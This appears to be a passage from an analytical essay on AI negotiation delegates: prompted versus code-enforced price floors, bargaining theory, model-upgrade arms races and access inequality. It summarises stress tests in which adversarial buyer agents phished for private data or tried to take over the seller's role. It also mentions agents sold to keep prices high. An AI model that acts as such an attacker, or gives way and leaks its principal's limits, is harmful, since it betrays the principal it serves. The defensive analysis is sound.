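A value of 10 means that the buyer doesn't contest. In the third column, the floor is worth something even against a counterpart whose power exceeds the delegate's resistance, so it is too pessimistic to say there that a commitment is only as firm as the counterpart is weak. The delegate's behavior after giving way matters about as much as how often it gives way.

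The table assumes the gap model, which the persuasion studies support better for long exchanges than for single messages.

More generally, a floor deters the buyer if

h / (1 − h) > (floor − price after giving way) / buyer's cost of delay

With the original numbers, the delegate must be at least five times as likely to hold as to give way, so r must exceed a by about 1.6. But a delay cost of 2 may be far too high for delegates that exchange messages in seconds. If it is 0.1, the delegate must hold 99% of the time, and r must exceed a by 4.6. The counterpart would then contest almost every prompted floor. The harm would be limited, though, because a delegate that holds 95% of the time would still sell at an average of 89.5.

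Higher floors are harder to defend because the buyer gains more by breaking them. The delegate that holds 73% of the time could deter the buyer with a floor of up to about 85.4. But a floor of 90, which the buyer would contest, still earns the seller more unless the delay from each successful defense costs the seller more than about 2.6.

### What the buyer has to know

A buyer who can't identify the seller's model has to go by how often delegates hold their floors on average. Suppose half of all sellers have delegates that hold 95% of the time, and the other half have delegates that hold 60% of the time. The average is 77.5%, below the 83% threshold, so the buyer contests every floor, and the strong delegates suffer from the reputation of the weak ones. If the weaker half held 75% of the time, the average would be 85%, and the buyer would pay every seller 90, so the weaker delegates would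 benefit from the reputation of the stronger ones.

The buyer could also learn by pushing and seeing what happens. Current models may not be very good at this, since none of the frontier models in *TERMS-Bench* formed more accurate beliefs about the counterpart over ten rounds. But if the buyer loses almost nothing from delay, it can contest every floor, and the premise that the buyer knows the gap matters much less.

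### Competing commitments in economics

Economists have long modeled bargaining as two sides each trying to commit to a position, but in their models neither side can argue the other out of its commitment. Bargainers differ in how much they would lose by backing down, or in the chance that they can't back down.

Crawford (1982) turned Schelling's idea into a formal game, which *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes and simplifies. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns its penalty for backing down, then chooses whether to do so. In the simplified version, each side's penalty is prohibitively large with probability q and zero otherwise.

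In one equilibrium, each side demands a share of (1 + q)/2. If q is 20%, each demands 60% of the surplus, so in the 100/60 sale the seller asks for 84 and the buyer offers 76. They settle at 80 if both can back down. If only one can, the side that can't back down gets its price. There is a 4% chance that neither can back down and the sale fails. Both sides would be slightly better off if they could agree to split the surplus evenly from the start.

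Crawford found that efficient outcomes are typically possible when commitments are likely to stick, but some risk of deadlock is unavoidable when they are unlikely enough to stick. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium has this risk if q is below one half. The risk arises because each side is tempted to demand more when the other will probably be free to give in. A market full of unreliable delegates could therefore still lose deals, because principals would set ambitious limits in the hope that the other delegate gives way. This conclusion depends on the assumptions, since Dutta also shows that deadlock disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, which can take any value in a range, and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down.

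In other models, bargainers choose commitments that they can revoke at a known cost. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) gives Schelling's example of union leaders who want $2 and persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. The leaders can still accept $1.60, but they might lose their jobs. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) proves that, under certain assumptions about these costs, a bargainer's share rises with the marginal cost of revoking the commitment.

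The other side's costs matter just as much. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works through a simple case in which backing down costs each side a fixed amount per unit conceded. Call these amounts k_S for the seller and k_B for the buyer. The seller's share of the surplus then lies between

k_S / (1 + k_S + k_B) and (1 + k_S) / (1 + k_S + k_B)

Making both sides far more stubborn hardly changes who gets what. If k_S is 4 and k_B is 1, the seller gets between 67% and 83%. If both costs are ten times higher, the range narrows to between 78% and 80%. As the costs keep rising in the same proportion, the seller's share approaches 80%, a 4 to 1 split.

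This is a relative theory of what a commitment earns, not a claim that the counterpart's skill determines whether it holds. A union leader backs down after weighing the loss of a job against a strike. A language model that sells at 82 with a floor of 90 loses nothing, so only the principal can bear a loss from revoking the commitment. Muthoo's result is therefore a better guide to principals who have staked money or reputation on a limit than to their delegates.

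A harsh demand also makes the opponent's refusal more credible, while a modest one leaves the opponent room to back down (Dutta 2023, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*). In the 100/60 sale, a buyer facing a floor of 99 would gain only 1 by paying it, so the buyer's threat to walk away is easy to believe.

### Obstinate types

Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) is closer to the situation of a buyer who doesn't know what kind of delegate it faces. In the model, each bargainer has some chance of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers can pretend to be obstinate. Once the two have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in, and the longer someone holds out, the more likely they really are obstinate.

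Let z be a side's chance of being obstinate. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, measures a side's weakness by how long it would take to convince the other that it will never concede. The weaker side has to concede immediately with some probability. If the two demand equal shares and are equally patient, that probability is

1 − z of the weaker side / z of the stronger side

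Suppose the seller insists on 90 and the buyer on 70, so each demands three quarters of the surplus. If the seller has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the buyer has a 1% chance, the buyer pays 90 immediately 90% of the time. If the seller's chance stays at 10% but the buyer's rises to 30%, the seller becomes the weaker side and accepts 70 immediately 67% of the time.

Demanding more also weakens a bargainer here. If the seller with the 10% chance insists on 95 instead of 90, the two sides are equally weak under Levin's formula, and the seller loses its tenfold advantage over the 1% buyer. Neither concedes immediately, and both lose surplus to delay. As obstinate types become very rare, only patience matters, and the more patient side gets the larger share. A principal can use the prompt to imitate patience to some extent.

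In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, a difference in the two sides' chances of being committed can affect the split even when both chances are small. Bargainers who turn out to be uncommitted can compromise instead of waiting for the other to surrender. For two risk-neutral sides who are equally good at haggling, the seller gets close to three quarters of the surplus if the seller is committed 3% of the time and the buyer 1%. In Abreu and Gul's model, such a threefold difference stops mattering as both chances approach zero. Tatur's assumption seems closer to how language models bargain, since the models in Liang and Xu's study moved toward even splits and usually settled in a few rounds. Still, as Chlass and Miettinen observe of this literature generally, conclusions about efficiency and shares depend heavily on how a bargainer can revoke a commitment.

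In AI negotiation, an obstinate type could be a delegate whose software prevents it from selling below 90. A delegate with the same floor only in its prompt would look identical at first, and could benefit from the resemblance. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) reports a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model in which participants imitated the obstinate types. But bargainers in that model can only wait each other out. A persuasive counterpart could expose an imitator much sooner, which makes the AI case harder for the weaker side than the theory suggests.

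### Ratios or differences

The gap model assumes that the *difference* between resistance and persuasive power decides whether a floor holds. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this form with one based on the *ratio*. He was writing about wars, lawsuits and lobbying, where C₁ and C₂ are the resources that two sides commit. The first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, is

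ratio form: C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

difference form: 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where m and k determine how much an advantage counts.

With m and k both equal to 1, a resistance of 3 against a power of 2 gives a commitment a 60% chance of holding under the ratio form and 73% under the difference form. Doubling resistance and power to 6 and 4 leaves the first figure at 60% but raises the second to 88%. So if both sides' models improve in proportion, commitments stay as firm as they were under the ratio form. Under the difference form, commitments that hold more than half the time become firmer, and those that hold less than half the time become weaker.

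The forms also differ when one side makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything if the other makes any effort, but under the difference form it still keeps something. Hirshleifer considers the difference form more realistic where there are refuges or imperfect information. Under that form, making no effort can make sense. In his example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side makes an effort of about 66 and wins 93% of the prize, while the second makes none and keeps 7%. Ewerhart and Sun later found, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, that at most one player makes an effort when luck plays a moderate or large part.

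Models acting as delegates sometimes break limits by mistake, and the difference form fits this fact better. If the counterpart makes no attempt to persuade, the ratio form implies that the floor always holds, whereas the difference form allows for some failures. The choice is hard to test further because the ratio form is just the difference form applied to logarithms. Researchers would need a measure of persuasive power that doesn't come from the success rates they are trying to predict.

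### Limits kept in code

The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* lists "Hard Rules", including never accepting a price above the reservation price, but this rule holds only if the model obeys it. Most experiments leave limits to the model in this way, so two of the four premises, that keeping the mandate is up to the model and that nothing else enforces it, are true by design.

A principal can instead have ordinary software check each offer and acceptance before it goes out. The software only has to compare two numbers, so no argument from the counterpart can affect the result. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, tested a system of this kind with a seller's floor of 90, an opening price of 180 and buyers who could pay up to 120. They wrote 50 adversarial buyer profiles, including buyers who made extremely low offers, phished for private information or tried to take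 over the seller's role. Without the system, a seller running on GPT-5.4-mini made a deal in 94% of negotiations but broke at least one rule in 88%. With it, no rule violation got through, and 96% of negotiations ended in a valid deal.

Purchasing delegates can have the same protection. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a design in which a planning program chooses how many sellers to approach and the highest price to pay, and an execution layer checks every action the language model proposes. The paper is mainly about the planning program and doesn't test the checks.

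Software can also fail, but not because a counterpart is persuasive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical case in which a company lowers its purchasing delegate's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The delegate checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A weak counterpart would benefit from this mistake as much as a strong one.

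Persuasion matters again if somebody can override the software. *Risks and Controls* recommends that a principal approve high-value transactions. This adds protection if the principal can only reject deals that the software would allow. But if the principal can also approve a price below the floor, the counterpart's delegate can try to persuade them to do so, and the floor holds only if they refuse.

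A buyer usually can't inspect the seller's software, so it may contest a coded floor as readily as a prompted one. But the seller loses much less from the attempt when the floor is coded, because the code prevents a sale at 82 whether or not the buyer believes in the floor. If the buyer's delegate is still willing to pay 90 after its arguments fail, the sale goes through at that price.

### Simple delegates and trained resistance

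A less capable delegate does not necessarily have a weaker commitment. The clearest example is a program that quotes 90 to everyone and recognizes only "accept" and "reject" as replies. Like a price tag, it has no intelligence, and nobody can talk it down. *Risks and Controls* describes a similar option for delegates that meet unknown counterparts on the open internet, which is to restrict them to a few actions and give up much of their flexibility.

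A simple delegate needn't be a bad bargainer, either. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices and a matching procedure then paired them. It compared language models with nine kinds of specialized program, from fixed concession rules to learned policies. The market's rules set the range of legal prices, and any delegate that made an offer outside its range forfeited that negotiation.

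The study compared each of nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with the two strongest programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The strongest language model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the highest raw profit of all the shippers' delegates, but the difference was not statistically significant. The language models were modest open models running on a single workstation, and one matched with a partner only 2.5% of the time because it kept timing out, so the study is poor evidence about frontier models. It does show that a narrow program can bargain well without being able to hold a conversation.

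Simple delegates can also limit the number of attempts by ending the conversation. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* studies bargainers who can threaten to leave unless the other side accepts their demand. When one side has this option and the other believes it might be obstinate enough to use it, bargaining power shifts toward the side that can influence the deadline. A program that closes the negotiation after three messages needs no skill to carry out the threat.

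Language models themselves can be stubborn without being very capable, as the differences among Cheng and You's similarly sized targets suggest. If training raised a delegate's resistance from 3 to 4, the delegate would hold 88% of the time against a power of 2, enough to deter the buyer in the original example. Commitment would then depend less on the delegate's capability, but it would still depend on the counterpart's power. Against a power of 3, the trained delegate would hold only as often as it did against a power of 2 before training.

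Rules outside the model can also help it resist attacks. Shi and colleagues derived three additional privacy rules from the failures of sellers running on Qwen-plus, then applied the same rules to sellers running on Claude. The share of attacks that led to a violation fell from 57.0% to 31.1% with Qwen-plus and from 52.8% to 25.0% with Claude. Many attacks still succeeded, and applying these rules, unlike checking a price, requires a judgment about meaning.

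Trained behavior may not carry over to actual use. One of the learned programs in the freight study had practiced against rivals but still lost to all eight other shippers' programs in two of the three market conditions. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between its inputs in training and its inputs in the market. A principal who buys a delegate trained to resist persuasion should test the installed version, not only the model on its own.

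### What rigidity costs

An unbreakable floor also blocks deals the seller would have wanted. Suppose the seller values the item at 60, while half of the buyers value it at 100 and the other half at 85, and the seller can't tell them apart. A flexible delegate that always splits the surplus evenly sells at 80 to the first group and 72.50 to the second, for an average gain of 16.25. A delegate with an unbreakable floor of 90 gains 30 from the first group and nothing from the second, for an average of 15. The unbreakable floor gains more only if more than about 56% of buyers are in the first group.

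A floor of 85 would solve this problem. Both groups would buy and the seller would gain 25 each time, assuming that buyers accept a deal that leaves them no worse off. But in a market with a wide range of buyers, the seller may not know what they will pay. A delegate that sometimes sells below its prompted floor can even help by saving sales to the second group, though it would be luck if it did so for the right buyers.

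Some deals are lost because of how the software handles a refusal. In a separate test with Qwen-plus, Shi and colleagues found that blocking bad proposals prevented all rule violations, but only 60% of negotiations ended in a valid deal. When the software instead replaced a price below the floor with the floor itself and checked the new offer, 94% ended in a valid deal, and the average negotiation fell from 8.54 rounds to 3.08. Every buyer in the test could afford the floor, so these results don't measure how many sales are lost when the floor is too high.

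A fixed approach can work less well under competition. In the freight study, one policy that had learned only from isolated negotiations beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, it ended up with a match in only 16% of negotiations, compared with 62% in the balanced market. A principal who sees a tough delegate do well when the other side has few alternatives shouldn't expect the same result when the delegate has many competitors.

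Two rigid delegates can also prevent a deal, as when the seller's has a floor of 90 and the buyer's has a ceiling of 70. Levin notes that a reputation for obstinacy is much more powerful if only one side can build it. A patient seller with the only rigid delegate in the market could do very well, but the advantage would shrink as buyers adopted the same technology.

### Absolute, relative and mixed robustness

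A posted price has absolute robustness, and so does a coded floor that nobody can override during the negotiation, because nothing the counterpart writes can affect whether the limit holds. A language model that gave way 40% of the time to every counterpart would also have absolute robustness, but that robustness would be so low that every buyer in the original example would contest its floor.

How firmly a delegate holds to a limit probably depends on the counterpart's strength if the limit exists only in the prompt and the counterpart can keep trying different arguments. The same is probably true of instructions that software can't easily check, such as keeping a deadline secret or refusing a contract clause that shifts too much risk. In a contract with many terms, a counterpart can leave the price above the minimum enforced in code and recover the money through delivery terms, warranties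 or payment dates.

A principal can combine the two. Suppose the prompt has a floor of 90 and the software has a floor of 85, so the delegate can still sell to buyers who value the item at 85. If the delegate gives way, the price now falls only to 85, so the buyer can gain 5 by contesting, rather than 10. With a delay cost of 2, the delegate deters the buyer if it holds more than 71% of the time. The delegate that holds 73% of the time, which wasn't enough before, can now sell at 90 without a contest, provided the buyer knows about the software's floor and doesn't treat it as the real one. If the buyer contests anyway, the average price is 88.7, compared with 87.3 without the software.

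Hard limits in code protect only what they cover. The 57.0% and 52.8% violation rates in Shi and colleagues' study are for sellers that had such limits but lacked the extra privacy rules. Ordinary sellers probably do better, because the study was a stress test with attacking buyers and the researchers had used a deliberately vulnerable seller prompt to derive the rules. But leaked information can be expensive even if the price check works perfectly. If the coded floor is 60, the seller can't sell at a loss, but a buyer that gets the delegate to reveal the floor may still buy at 61.

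## Are principals pushed to buy the strongest delegate?

A price floor set in code can stop a bad sale, but it can't get a better price above the floor. A principal may want a stronger model to do that, and so may the principal on the other side. A common worry is an arms race in which everyone pays for the best model and nobody gains on anybody else. Whether this happens depends mostly on what the upgrade costs and whether better models create new trade or only divide existing trade differently.

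### The purchase game

Project Deal supplies the numbers for a simple version. By Anthropic's estimates, a seller with the stronger model gets $2.68 more for the same item, and a buyer with the stronger model pays $2.45 less. Suppose that both sides start with the weaker model and that either can upgrade for a fee per sale. The estimates treat the two effects as additive, so if both sides upgrade, the price rises by only $0.23. With a fee of $1, the changes in each side's gain are:

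| | Buyer keeps the weaker model | Buyer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the weaker model** | Seller 0, buyer 0 | Seller −2.45, buyer +1.45 |
| **Seller upgrades** | Seller +1.68, buyer −2.68 | Seller −0.77, buyer −1.23 |

Upgrading makes the seller $1.68 better off and the buyer $1.45 better off, whatever the other side does. But if both upgrade, both end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

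For a fee f, the seller upgrades if f is below $2.68 and the buyer if f is below $2.45. When both upgrade, the seller ends up with $0.23 − f and the buyer with −$0.23 − f, so the game is a dilemma for any fee between $0.23 and $2.45. Below $0.23, the seller comes out slightly ahead at the buyer's expense. Between $2.45 and $2.68, only the seller upgrades, and above $2.68 neither does.

The 23-cent difference doesn't show that sellers gain more from an upgrade than buyers, because the published p-values imply that each of the two price effects could be off by $2 or more in either direction. The difference also disappears for people who both buy and sell. The average participant in the real run made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having the stronger model for the week was worth about 2.7 × (2.68 + 2.45), or $14. On price alone, any weekly fee up to that amount produces a dilemma in which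 each person gains by upgrading, but if everyone upgrades, the price effects cancel out and each person is poorer by the fee.

### When better models make more deals

In Project Deal, Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, and a deal normally benefits both sides. If the surplus is half the price, as in the 100/60 sale, an average $20 item creates a surplus of $10, or $5 for each side. Two extra deals are then worth about $10 to the user, which raises the private value of an upgrade from $14 to about $24.

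Whether everyone gains when everyone upgrades depends on how many of these deals are new. Let m be the number of extra deals that each person makes when the whole market upgrades. Each person's net gain is then

5 × m − weekly fee

At a fee of $8, everyone gains $2 if m is 2, loses $3 if m is 1, and loses $8 if Opus users were only making deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Each person wants to upgrade in all three cases, so we can't tell from their choices whether the result is good or bad for the market. m could even exceed 2, because a new deal benefits the counterpart as well as the principal whose delegate found it.

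Anthropic never ran an all-Haiku market, so nobody knows what m was. The real all-Opus run had slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three, which is weak evidence that m was low. As another rough guide, the best tier of models in Liang and Xu's study of supply contracts created about 9% more surplus than the weakest. An improvement of that size in Project Deal would have been worth about $2 a person. Everyone would then gain from a general upgrade that cost less than $2 each, but individuals would be willing to pay several times as much.

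*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) studied people who could use AI assistance while bargaining in groups, and found that one person's use of a delegate also benefited the others. If that is typical, people may use delegates too little, since they ignore the benefit to everyone else. But upgrading to a better delegate is different from using one at all, because the first delegate may find trades that people would have missed, while the upgrade mostly shifts the price.

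### The same problem with lawyers

People have long hired agents to improve their side of a dispute, and economists have measured what happens when both sides do it. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. When the two sides couldn't agree, each submitted a proposed raise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two without compromise. In 814 cases, the employer's offer won this often:

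| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helped a lot if the other side didn't have one. When both sides had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the difference between 41% and 45% could easily be chance.

The study's model has the same structure as the purchase game. Let a be the amount by which a lawyer shifts the expected raise and x the lawyer's fee, both as a share of the wage bill. A side that hires alone gains a − x, and if both hire, each loses x. This is a dilemma whenever a is greater than x. After adjusting for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that an employer's lawyer lowered the raise the arbitrator favored by 2.48 percentage points and that a union's lawyer raised it by 2.12. They put the value of a permanent 1% raise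 at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, and legal fees at about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. Hiring a lawyer was therefore worthwhile for each side even in a police department with five or ten officers.

The parties took years to act on this. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end, about 90% of employers and 90% of unions used a lawyer. Employers new to arbitration hired a lawyer 57% of the time, compared with 68% for those that had been through it at least four times before.

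The towns and unions chose whether to hire a lawyer, so the study lacks the random assignment used in Project Deal. If lawyers turn down weak cases, they will seem more effective than they are. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem in pay disputes, where a lawyer can improve the case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They found some sign of this in the early years, when employers with lawyers offered raises about 0.6 percentage points higher than those without, but none after 1983.

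According to the study, if one side could see the other's lawyer arrive and hire its own at once, there would be no advantage in going first and no dilemma. In New Jersey there was an advantage because months could pass between hearings. With AI delegates, the advantage could remain even though a principal can switch models in a minute, because a buyer usually can't see which model the seller is using and so has nothing to react to. A town, by contrast, can see that the union has brought a lawyer. Not being able to see the other side's model would also make any agreement to stick to cheap models hard to check.

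One side may also gain more from upgrading than the other, in which case there may be no dilemma. In the shopping experiments of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, a seller facing a buyer that used DeepSeek-R1 cut the average discount by 11.2 percentage points by using R1 instead of GPT-3.5. A buyer facing a seller that used R1 raised the discount by only 3.1 points by making the same upgrade. If the upgrade had cost 5% of the retail price, only sellers would have bought it. Buyers would have paid more for their goods, but the two sides would not have spent money on upgrades that canceled out.

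### Who profits from the rivalry

In the purchase game, the two principals gain almost nothing when both upgrade to the stronger model. A company that sells the model to both could still charge the seller nearly $2.68 and the buyer nearly $2.45, or $5.13 a sale, because each would pay to avoid being the only one without it.

Hadfield and Koh consider it a distinctive feature of the market for AI agents that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents the other buyers have. This need not always lead to an arms race. One type of agent may work better with others of its own type, so it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, much as a telephone does. Another may do especially well against a popular rival, perhaps by exploiting its weaknesses, and so become more valuable as the rival spreads. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a developer could sell competing firms agents that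 are good at keeping prices high. The firms would be happy to buy the same agent, and their customers would pay higher prices.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller can earn the most in such a market, where each buyer cares who gets the item. It starts from the example of Ukraine after the breakup of the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles on Ukraine's territory, but they paid Ukraine to dismantle them because they feared who else might get them.

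Suppose a laboratory will license a new negotiating model to only one of three competing firms. The model raises that firm's profit by 10 and reduces the profit of each of the other two by 6. The laboratory tells each firm that a rival will get the model if the firm refuses to take part. A firm that buys the model gains 10 and avoids losing 6, so the laboratory can charge just under 16. But it earns more by charging each firm just under 6 for a promise that nobody gets the model, which brings in just under 18. In general, this is more profitable than selling when the total harm to the other firms (here 12) exceeds the winner's benefit (here 10).

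The three firms end up paying 18 for things to stay as they were. They would be better off if all of them ignored the laboratory, but that plan is unstable because, if the other two refuse to take part, the third gains by buying the model for slightly less than 10.

Jehiel and colleagues assume a single item and a single seller who can be trusted to carry out its threats. The single-item assumption doesn't fit software well, because a laboratory can sell the same model to everyone and usually wants to. Their result is more relevant to exclusive licenses, early access, and models trained for one client. Even in those cases, if a second laboratory has a similar model, the first laboratory's promise to keep its own off the market is worth little.

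Competition between laboratories should make the ordinary purchase game less costly too. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people who use AI to impress an evaluator, such as job applicants writing cover letters. When two or more providers offer the same technology, membership fees fall to zero and the price of use falls to the cost of computing. If the same happened with delegates, both sides would still upgrade, but they would waste only the computing cost. If providers have to pay for development first, however, a second provider may stay out because it could never recover its costs, and the first can then charge a monopoly price.

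Vaccari also finds that a provider can profit by improving its tool for weaker applicants, even if those applicants don't pay for it. Once a weak applicant can easily produce a good letter, a strong applicant needs an even better one to stand out, and so buys more assistance. Vaccari models job applications, not bargaining, but a company that sells delegates to both sides of a market has a similar opportunity, since every improvement to the seller's delegate gives the buyer a reason to upgrade.

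### Getting ahead and keeping up

Buying the strongest model and keeping up with the other side are different goals, and they can lead to different purchases. A principal who only wants to keep up can settle for a cheap model as long as the counterpart has one too, while a principal who wants the strongest model will look for the best on the market, whoever the counterpart is.

Data from a court arbitration program in Pittsburgh, which Ashenfelter and colleagues also discuss, show how these can separate. The plaintiff received 60% of the claim on average if neither side had a lawyer, 82% if only the plaintiff did, 24% if only the defendant did, and 65% if both did. A plaintiff's lawyer traditionally takes a third of the award. After that fee, the plaintiff keeps:

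| | Plaintiff has no lawyer | Plaintiff has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Defendant has no lawyer** | 60% | 55% |
| **Defendant has a lawyer** | 24% | 43% |

A defendant has good reason to hire a lawyer first, because doing so cuts the average award from 60% to 24% of the claim. The plaintiff would lose 5 points by hiring first but gains 19 by following the defendant, and so hires a lawyer only to keep up. With lawyers on both sides, the plaintiff ends up with 43% instead of 60%, and the defendant pays 65% plus legal fees.

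In the purchase game, the motive to get ahead and the motive to catch up are equally strong. When two sides with equal roles divide a fixed surplus, one side's gain from moving ahead equals what the other can win back by catching up. The motives differ in strength when falling behind causes harm beyond a worse split. For example, a weak delegate might reveal its budget to a strong counterpart or agree to a deal that loses money.

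To commit to a firm floor, a seller also only needs a delegate tough enough for the buyers it meets. In the example of the contested floor, raising a delegate's resistance from 3 to 4 was enough to deter a buyer with a persuasive power of 2. Raising it to 5 would add nothing until the buyer upgraded.

In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) describe part of what buyers will pay as "preemptive", meaning that it reflects a desire to limit the harm from a rival's purchase. They also find that some buyers do best to stay out of the market, although this doesn't protect them from the harm. A small firm that can't outspend its customers on delegates may be in this position, and would then do better to save the fee and accept somewhat worse terms.

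### What weakens the pressure

Principals can only respond to losses they know about, and Haiku users in Project Deal showed little sign of noticing theirs. Anthropic compared the prices of 44 items that each model sold once. The results imply that the difference between an item's two prices typically varied by about $9 around its average, so someone would need to sell about 45 items twice, once with each model, before an advantage of $2.68 stood out from chance. No household will do this, but a retailer that negotiates thousands of contracts could do it in an afternoon, so firms are likely to feel pressure to buy the strongest delegate long before consumers do.

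Ignorance can also lead people to spend too much. In Anthropic's experiment, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used, but hardly any of them could have judged how much a better one was worth. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that a cautious client may hire a lawyer to avoid a disaster even when the fee exceeds the expected benefit. A provider of delegates could use the same fear to sell an expensive tier.

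The mid-tier models in Liang and Xu's study already made almost no loss-making deals, so a firm that mainly wants to avoid mistakes doesn't need a stronger one. There is more reason to keep upgrading if the firm wants a larger share of the surplus, since GPT-5.2 still did considerably better than GPT-5-mini when the two negotiated with each other.

It is also hard to tell which model is the strongest delegate, because capability is a poor guide when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu present this as a qualification of Project Deal. A principal may gain more by testing a few models in the role it needs filled, or by changing the patience setting in the prompt, than by moving to a more expensive tier. The other side can do the same, so the rivalry continues, but both options cost less than a permanent subscription.

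In theory, a more powerful model can also make its owner worse off. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no costs. If each chooses its best response to the other, both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose the first firm's software can't produce fewer than 5 units. The second firm then does best to cut its output to 3.5, the price falls to 3.5, and the first firm earns 17.5. The first firm gains because its delegate has fewer options and the second firm adjusts to that.

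Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, study games with a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, if some other outcome would be better for both players, then one player can always improve its own result by giving up some of its options. In one example, two players move along a chain of 50 states, and later states give the first player a higher payoff. The second player moves them forward only if the first is sufficiently unlikely to choose its most selfish action. The first player's payoff broadly rises as its range of strategies shrinks, because the second player has a reason to move them forward when the first can't be fully selfish.

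This gives little reason to buy a weak model. "Less expressive" here means having a smaller set of strategies to choose from, and removing a few well-chosen strategies from GPT-5.2 would not produce GPT-4o-mini. Under the theorem, a helpful restriction exists, but finding it may require knowing the other player's aims. The theorem also doesn't apply when two sides haggle over a fixed surplus, since no outcome is then better for both. In that case, Handina and Mazumdar find that more options generally help. The theorem is more useful in negotiations where delay or deadlock destroys surplus, but there a principal could buy the strong model and restrict it.

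### What principals can buy

Prices for AI agents usually combine a subscription with a charge for use. In Vaccari's example, from October 2026, Anthropic charged Claude Enterprise customers a fee for each user plus the cost of the computing they used, while individual plans came with an allowance and let customers pay for more. More capable models also tend to cost more per token, so a better delegate costs more each time it negotiates, especially if it haggles for longer.

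A subscription favors principals who trade a lot. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price. If the effect on second-hand goods carries over to other deals, an extra $20 a month would pay for itself at about $160 of negotiated purchases or sales a month. Few households negotiate that much, but almost any firm does. A principal that has already paid for the subscription also has no reason to use a weaker model for small deals until the allowance runs out.

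At the end of 2026, the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released. If a laboratory used one of these in its own negotiations, or lent it to a favored partner, no counterpart could buy a model to match it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best commercial ones.

Free models trail the best ones by some months, so a principal who pays for the best model gets a temporary lead. A principal who can wait will get today's best performance for only the cost of running a free model. That is good enough for tasks with a fixed standard, such as working out whether a contract loses money. It helps less with dividing a surplus, because the counterpart may have moved to a better model by then.

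Turning a free model into a working delegate also takes resources. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Inequality* that users of open-weight models still need computing power, engineering skill and the surrounding software, all of which large firms can get more easily. Customers who rent a model from its developer avoid this work, but they depend on the developer for access and have little control over updates. An update could change how a delegate bargains without the principal knowing.

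### Whether cheap delegates narrow the gap

Sharp and colleagues use "agentic inequality" to mean differences in power and results that come from unequal access to AI agents. They divide it into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether someone can get an agent, can afford it and knows how to use it. Quality includes a model's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, which is close to what bargaining studies measure as a profile. These aspects of quality can change separately, so a cheap model might catch up in intelligence but still lack access to the price databases that a large firm's delegate can search.

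Quantity is easy to overlook in two-sided experiments, but it could matter as much as quality. Suppose a buyer can get each seller down to that seller's lowest price, and that these lowest prices are spread evenly between 60 and 100. If the buyer's delegates approach n sellers, the best price they can expect is

60 + 40 / (n + 1)

The price is 80 with one seller, 70 with three, and 64 with nine. Going from one seller to three saves the buyer 10, about the same proportion of the price as a better model saved buyers in Project Deal. Several cheap delegates could therefore do better than one expensive delegate that talks to a single seller. This works only if the delegates compare the offers, and the shopping models in *Magentic Marketplace* strongly tended to take the first one. Richer principals can also run more delegates, so using several may widen the gap between principals as easily as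 narrow it.

*Agentic Inequality* expects broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses. Where the gains from better models shrink, a cheap "good-enough" tier may serve most people well. Such an agent could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and haggle for people who have never had anyone to do it for them. Several studies of AI tools at work found that the least experienced employees benefited most, but those employees still did the job themselves. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this pattern would hold once agents do the whole job. They also warn that people with few alternatives will rely on their agents most and suffer most if the service is poor.

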